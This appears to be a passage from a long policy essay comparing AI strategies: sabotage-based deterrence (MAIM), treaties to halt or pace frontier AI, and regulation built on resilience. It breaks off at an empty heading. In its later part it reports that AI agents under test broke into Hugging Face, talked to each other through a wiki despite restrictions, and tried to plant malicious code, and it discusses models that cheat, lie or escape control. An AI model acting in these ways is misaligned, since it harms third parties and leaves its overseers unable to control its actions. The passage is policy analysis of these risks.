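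Even perfect information would not settle where to draw the line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a developer can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own. Abecassis thinks this is far too late, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably good at AI research too, so a company could switch from permitted to forbidden work very quickly. He would draw the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and so prevent advanced AI development altogether.

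Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precisely defined threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Although they have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, nobody has taken down the US power grid.

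The example shows that vague threats can work, but the automation of research involves no sudden, obvious event like a blackout. AI already speeds up research that people still direct, and a foreign analyst would struggle to say which further change amounted to a bid for sole control.

### Stopping a project

Sabotage may delay a project without ending it. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. He admits the sample is small.

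A government could also spread training over many sites or move it underground. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he did earlier with two colleagues at RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit only a few buildings to interrupt one training run, however. It would have to hit far more to stop a determined country from starting again.

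Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are vulnerable and that protecting them would take significant time and effort, which would make their builders less competitive. Delaney adds that China might try a subtler form of sabotage by inserting hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claiming to have done so, and the US military might then be afraid to use the model.

These replies describe present conditions, which could change. If the chance of stopping the project in the illustration falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the limit falls from 10 to 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to deterrence as an alternative to racing, worry that frontier projects might become very hard to hack or infiltrate. The threat would then depend on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

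A threat to wreck a project also gives a state little incentive to abandon it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues observed that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival wrecked it. It might as well continue and hope the project survives. Abecassis concludes that the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on other parts of the economy. Such a threat is more likely to lead to a wider war.

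Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because the state must spend heavily on protection and may choose a less provocative line of research. If it ignores every warning, its rivals learn what it intends. These are real benefits, but they only slow a bid and reveal it, while the original promise was that nobody would make one.

### The risk of war

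A strike on a data centre is an attack on another country's territory. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Washington could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres.

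Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States, China and Russia all have them, so the comparison is of little use for judging sabotage among those three, which is the most important case.

Supporters can still point out that a state would escalate gradually, starting with something much milder than a missile. But the milder steps are also the least likely to stop a well-protected project. A government whose cyberattack failed would have to choose between accepting the project and doing something far more dangerous. Russia might face that choice soonest. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

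RAND's later work responds to the same fear with nearly opposite advice. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller had already set out three ways to avert such attacks: protect the projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure rivals and reward their restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues also want reassurance, but they would keep the projects vulnerable to attack.

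### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that AI sabotage meets none of them clearly. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear launch | Some level of AI progress, hard to define |
| Warning | Usually visible in time | Progress may stay hidden |
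| Who attacked | Usually clear | Attackers can disguise cyberattacks |
| Effect of the response | Devastation, almost certainly | Uncertain, perhaps only delay |
| Control of the technology | Weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape its builder's control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have discussed any |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider many of these comparisons beside the point. MAD deters by retaliation after an attack, while MAIM deters by sabotage before a project succeeds. A government whose training runs keep failing has a reason to give up even if it never learns who is responsible. They offer MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. They also note that MAD survived even though its assumptions often fit reality poorly.

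That answers the complaint about attribution, but not Mazarr's objection that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War never turned into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side prepares to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper, puts the difference in a formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lets π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

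(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 if π is 0.5, and more than 100,000 if π is 0.01. A well-protected arsenal keeps π close to zero, so both sides can wait.

In the paper's version of an AGI race, waiting is dangerous. The country in second place has almost nothing left to retaliate with if the leader succeeds, and it shares the ruin if the leader's system escapes control. On those assumptions, a threat to retaliate afterwards is worthless, so Hendrycks and colleagues need sabotage to happen before either outcome. The same assumptions would tempt a nervous government to act early, on poor evidence. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals would survive AGI, the country in second place could still retaliate and would have much less reason to attack.

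### Whether governments think this way

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM will describe what actually happens, assuming that the United States leads and China has to decide whether to interfere. The estimate is the product of three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that Washington will then back down instead of risking a world war. These figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is plausible.

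Mazarr sees little sign of such thinking so far. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the spread of AI matters as much as the power of the best models. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Export controls slow a rival's projects but do not threaten to destroy them.

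Intelligence agencies may well have prepared attacks on foreign data centres, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to do routinely, and outsiders would probably not know. But a secret plan cannot deter a government that is unaware of it. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects.

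## The case for agreed limits on AI development

Under MAIM, each state would have to guess which projects its rivals would attack. Supporters of agreed limits want rival governments to decide together, in writing, which projects are off limits before any state comes close to pursuing one.

Advocates of agreed limits argue mainly from self-interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, calls the contest for AGI "a race where everyone could lose". If nobody can control a superintelligence, a government can see that it would be better off if neither it nor its rival built one, even if it doesn't trust the rival or care about the rival's people.

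*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, makes the fullest case for the premise. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by an automated process, not from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why the model acts as it does. Developers also still fail at easier problems. Users can trick models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on tasks or lie despite efforts to stop them. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning authors, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey measures only opinion, but its respondents know the technology.

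A government could accept the argument without being sure of the premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 90% confident of winning a race. It values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 0, joint restraint at 60 and loss of control at −200. If whoever builds superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it, the expected values are:

- Both race: 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 32
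- Both hold back: 60
- It holds back alone: −0.2 × 200 = −40

Supporters want an agreement, not just one government setting a good example, because joint restraint is the best result and lone restraint is the worst. With these values, restraint beats racing once the chance of losing control passes about 10%. A government that puts the chance at 2% expects a value of 84 from racing, so it will refuse to sign.

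Three kinds of agreement are on offer:

| | Halt until safety is shown | Deliberate pacing | Narrow red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to sign | The United States and China, then nearly every other state | Leading companies, then democratic governments, then China if possible | The states whose developers could cross the line |
| What they would give up | Larger models, much AI research and the privacy of their data centres | Some speed and some commercial secrecy | The listed capabilities or uses |
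| What would trigger the limit | The treaty's entry into force | Capabilities outrunning safety work | A test or incident that shows a model at the line |

### A halt until safety is shown

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, their draft limits computing power instead:

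- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a training run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Further training of models that already exist is banned above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low enough that no developer could train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

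The draft also requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) into declared, monitored sites within 120 days. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Training a forbidden model on a cluster below the limit would therefore take a long time, unless someone secretly linked many small clusters, which the draft also forbids.

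Limits on computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in three years, which is low enough to be legal. They therefore want to ban research on better training methods as well, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Without that ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

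The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities. The halt might last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a several-year record of solving alignment problems and a single AI project that the whole world monitors.

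The drafters think it would be a mistake to wait for a clearer warning, because developers can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They especially wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research. They argue that after that point, governments would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this point is closer than it was when they wrote, and may have arrived. A treaty signed now would probably have to be more intrusive than the 2025 draft.

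Some public campaigns want to go at least as far. An American group called Irreplaceable is spending more than a million dollars on a campaign demanding a halt to all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In a September poll by AP and its polling partner, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but that view falls well short of support for a treaty like this one.

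### Deliberate pacing

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it.

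The signatories made a modest request for a brake that governments could use if it ever became necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they did not say who would decide. The blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, perhaps for these reasons. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down by itself.

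Amodei went further six weeks later. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

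1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside inspectors continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

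Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Training would continue under all three steps, but more slowly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for American legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

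One of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a good objection to an American pause, but it doesn't apply to a halt that China has joined and is complying with. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, the real disagreement is about safety. Amodei believes companies can build advanced AI safely if they take care, while Scher and colleagues think early AGI systems may be unable to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence, or may not be trustworthy enough to try.

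Even the first step, letting inspectors in, has proved awkward. Zvi finds that companies have not given inspectors full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. If American companies limit the access of inspectors they invited, Chinese companies would probably give foreign inspectors even less.

Amodei's position also invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a centre at Fudan University in China, emphasises that the company made an earlier appeal in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a share sale. Amodei's warnings may still be true,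 but these criticisms are a strong reason for public authorities to set the pace, since a slowdown designed by the leading company might mostly protect its lead.

### Narrow red lines

Governments could forbid a few specific things and leave most AI development alone. At a 2024 dialogue in Beijing, participants proposed a list of such prohibitions, which Amadori and colleagues quote. One would rule out AI that substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction. States would give up little by accepting it, and a terrorist with a new virus would threaten China as much as the United States.

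International law already has prohibitions this narrow. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. But somebody has to choose to build such a laser, whereas a model may acquire a dangerous ability that its developers never sought. The developers might discover it only after training, when spies could already steal the model. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit computing power instead because nobody can forecast what a new model will be able to do. Negotiators would also have to define "substantially" with a test that both sides could run.

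Red lines work best for limiting how AI is used and for preventing present-day misuse. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to AP. To enforce that red line, officials would need to know how close each project was to superintelligence, and they would soon be regulating training much as the MIRI treaty does.

### Objections and replies

Any signatory might cheat. Supporters reply that inspectors could look for the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training needs, and for the people with the skills to do the forbidden research, who number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. A state that believed superintelligence to be uncontrollable would also expect to gain nothing by building it in secret, so the danger is a government that signs while privately expecting to keep control of it.

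Nuclear treaties are only a partly reassuring precedent. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues say a single failure with superintelligence would be intolerable, yet their draft agreement leaves the world's AI chips working, so a country that withdrew could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but they judged this politically too difficult.

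Many Americans worry that a pause would help China catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint halt would avoid that, but they acknowledge that the United States would still give up its lead. Amodei instead wants to keep democracies as far ahead as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. American politicians will find that easier to accept, but it gives Beijing very little reason to sign an agreement, since China would be agreeing to stay behind.

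Enforcement would require considerable power over private life and science. Officials would track chips, read training code and interview researchers, and the American and Chinese governments would together decide what everyone else could build. Treaty members could escalate from sanctions to disrupting the projects of states that refused to stop, which would again carry the risks of sabotage. Scher and colleagues respond that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is stronger for readers who think superintelligence can be controlled than for those who accept the treaty's main premise that nobody could control it.

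A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits, and some people would die of diseases that it might have cured. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even if advanced AI could prevent every one of those deaths, removing the whole 10% risk would be worth about 13 years of delay. By this rough calculation, a pause of a year or two is easy to justify. Justifying a halt of decades would require a higher estimate of the risk or counting future generations as well.

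### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected global regulation of AI on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen chaired by Xi Jinping. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to The Daily Jagran (2026), using "SI" to mean AI in general. He acknowledged some risk, saying that it had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. But his refusal was broad enough to cover a treaty, international limits on the pace of development and perhaps even red lines.

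China dismissed Amodei's plan in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", but this is a second-hand account, so it is uncertain whether Xi himself said this. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This complaint has some basis, since Amodei's proposal includes chip restrictions.

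The two refusals differ in that Trump objects to international control as such, while Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, on terms that would widen access to it. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said in July. It is unclear from this whether Beijing would accept a cap that bound both countries equally, because Amodei did not offer one.

Scher and colleagues predicted that leaders would become willing to act once they understood the danger, but the warnings and hacking incidents of 2026 have not persuaded Trump. The drafters allow for slow progress by proposing to begin with transparency and confidence-building. The hotline for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September would fit that first stage, although it places no limits on AI.

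## The case for resilience and ordinary regulation

If AI spreads through society as slowly as electricity did, governments have time to adapt and don't have to win an AI race or negotiate a halt to development. They can strengthen their defences against accidents and misuse, and regulate AI where people use it, much as they regulate cars and medicines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

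"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By "normal" it means that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it, and that its effects depend on what institutions do with it. It argues that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. It also argues that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and predicts that AI alone would be far better at few real-world tasks.

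### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Narayanan, in the slides of a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example:

1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Adoption: a person or firm decides to use the product, perhaps to make simple apps.
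4. Diffusion: use spreads, and organisations, habits and laws change to fit it.

A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Electric power did little to visibly raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from merely installing electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

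Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Hospitals that have been through this will test the next tool for longer, however capable it is.

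The prediction of slow change therefore doesn't require AI research to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even AI that improved its own design would still face external limits, such as the need for real-world trials or new laws. This is their main disagreement with people who expect a runaway acceleration in AI research once AI does most of it.

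### Spreading a technology or inventing it first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to rivalry between states. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, by spreading it through the whole economy. Small productivity gains in many industries add up to more than large profits in one new industry. To get these widespread gains, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can put the technology to work, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

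Japan is one of his cases. In the 1980s it led in consumer electronics, computer hardware and semiconductors, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never became the leading power. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, American firms put computers to use across the workforce more successfully because the United States had a broader supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

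On this theory, the US government should worry less about who trains the best model and more about whether American factories, hospitals and offices can use one. China's AI Plus plan would be a more serious challenge than a Chinese laboratory that caught up at the frontier. Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*.

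The Japanese case is suggestive but isn't enough to prove the argument. Japan's property and share prices also collapsed in the early 1990s, which would have hurt its economy however well it used computers. And no earlier general-purpose technology could do the research needed to improve itself. If AI gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage within a year or two, a rival with better technical colleges would have no time to benefit from them.

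### Why restrictions might make a country more fragile

Nonproliferation policies for AI include chip export controls, licences to build or release powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these policies would leave a country worse protected.

- If thousands of products depend on two or three models, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it. Computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.
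- Defenders lose useful tools. A model that refuses to look for software flaws can't help a power company find its own, while a determined attacker can train a different model.
- Fewer outside researchers can study the most capable systems closely enough to make them safer.
- Officials who rely on keeping AI scarce may neglect other defences, and then one theft of model weights, or one cheaper training method, removes the only barrier.

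*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that attempts to keep advanced AI from the public will probably fail soon, because it estimates that people can get capabilities close to the frontier within a few months, through open-weight models and paid access. A government that wanted to stop this would have to approve model releases, and might eventually control what researchers could publish. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but the paper argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Supporters of a treaty would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck, though a weaker one.

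The argument is stronger against a permanent system of licences than against a short delay. A rule that held back one powerful model for three months would hardly create a monoculture, because its competitors would stay on the market. It would also give software companies that time to repair flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They think government testing before release could help defenders prepare, and they call chip export controls a "modest intervention", though a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from the public.

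They also reject the kind of calculation that treaty supporters use, which multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They say governments should instead prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. That is sensible advice, but governments still have to judge probabilities, because declining to restrict AI is also a bet that the danger is small enough.

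### What a government would do

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. A government that made it the centre of its AI policy would have a long list of fairly unglamorous jobs:

- Secure software and infrastructure: it would pay for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which can't afford them, and reward people who report flaws.
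- Biodefence: it would require better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to misuse AI themselves.
- Incident reporting: companies would have to report serious failures, and the law would protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- Liability: companies would pay for damage that their AI agents caused.
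- Training for officials: agencies would hire technical staff and practise for emergencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants public bodies to stress-test themselves and to require a human official's approval for high-stakes decisions.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose better containment would cost a developer $5 million and prevent a 10% chance of $100 million in damage to other companies. The expected damage is $10 million, so the precaution is worth taking, but a developer that will never have to pay for the damage saves $5 million by skipping it. If the developer is liable, its expected costs are lower when it takes the precaution. This incentive is much weaker when nobody can trace the harm to its cause, or when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

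For everyday uses, each existing regulator would deal with AI in its own field, so the medicines regulator would judge a diagnostic tool and the aviation regulator an autopilot. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where American regulators issued licences and could revoke them. Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, lost a licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo. The two researchers are wary of rules that label a whole field "high-risk", since reading a scanned insurance form is much less dangerous than deciding a claim. (The EU AI Act uses such categories.)

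Some rules would speed up AI. A 2000 US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online commerce. But a government can move too fast, as New York City did when it launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

The programme's greatest weakness may be its reliance on government to carry it out. A president can restrict a company with a single order, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at this kind of work and had done little of it by May 2026. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking than bypass it, but that would be of little use against an attack that came before the repairs were finished.

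### How quickly AI is spreading

The adoption evidence in the 2025 essay comes from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a gain of 25% in each hour of use. Those figures predate today's agents, but the wider economy still looked fairly ordinary in 2026. Derek Thompson, a writer who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation, accepted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and jobs and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable.

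Firms have good reasons to be slow, since even the leading models fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's trial.

Slow adoption supports the normal view less than it seems to, because the other side expected it too. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and a co-author agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would broadly behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies developed and deployed such a system within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

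Evidence about AI research itself is therefore more telling. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. Such a loop can sustain itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large. If a gain of 10 units let AI find another 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total would approach 20, and further progress would again depend on people, money and chips.

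Nobody has shown that the second case applies. The single speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with either case. Still, the trend is uncomfortable for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement and have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. They also joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in predicting that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. If the result holds up, it would weaken that prediction but not quite refute it, because mathematics needs no laboratory.

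Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to do for AI research what it has already done for mathematics. He thinks governments and companies should probably slow down now, while they build the security and oversight they would need in order to stop later.

### Attackers don't wait for adoption

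Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument about slow diffusion does not cover misuse. A hospital may take years to change its software, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. Their argument about misuse relies instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. Security researchers have for years had automated tools that find software flaws faster than any person can, and these tools became mainly defensive because anyone could download them.

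But organisations still have to repair a flaw after it is found, and those with the weakest defences are often the slowest to adopt technology. The researchers' own account of diffusion therefore suggests that attackers could have a long head start. The researchers accept that the transition will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

The incidents of 2026 exposed a larger gap in the original argument, which held that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Other OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. *Is This the Singularity* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands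 of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including the hacking of an Australian government website. "Problematic" is a broad category, so the total is weak evidence of how many were serious.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now think AI might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and they want urgent action.

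They still regard the break-ins mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so companies should spend more on these controls and governments should make companies liable for what their agents do. They also note that the agents did little serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, which gave everyone a warning. Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same attack. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents had not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

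Both readings fit what happened. The incident shows that a leading company neglected available precautions, which is a strong argument for liability and regulation. It is much weaker evidence that the next failure will also be visible and mild, because more capable agents might be better at hiding.

### What the other views could accept

The two sides of the *Common Ground* statement disagree about almost everything after 2030, but both support independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and wider use of AI in the economy. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with past technologies but says the policy conclusions may be right, because it would be dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

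Few supporters of the other three views have addressed every measure on the list, so most entries below are inferences from each group's goals.

| Measure | Staying ahead | Deterrence | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing hospitals, power grids and public software | Yes, since rivals might attack them | Yes, provided AI projects stay vulnerable | Yes |
| Biodefence | Yes | Yes, since terrorists are a main worry | Yes |
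| Incident reports and audits | Yes, if they cost developers little time | Yes, since they help rivals judge a project | Yes, as practice for inspections |
| Liability | Divided, since it may slow developers | Probably | Yes, but not as a substitute for limits |
| Training for officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wide release of open-weight models | Divided | No, for the most dangerous models | No, above the agreed limit |

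Even with agreement on these measures, states could still provoke each other. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can build institutions for living with AI only if competing powers remain stable enough to let them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left military AI out of their 2025 analysis, so a defence ministry that adopted their whole domestic programme would still have to decide whether to race.

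Open-weight models are the hardest item to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting these models for now, while staying ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so if it changed course, it could restrict only later models.

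## What US leaders believe and have done

None of the four strategies would achieve much without the US government, because American companies build most of the leading models. US leaders have said contradictory things about AI, so their actions are better evidence of what they believe. Speeches take little effort, and politicians adapt them to their audience. Creating an office or task force is stronger evidence, because it takes people and attention away from other work. Binding rules are the strongest evidence, because officials who impose them accept some drawbacks and companies that break them can be punished.

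### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

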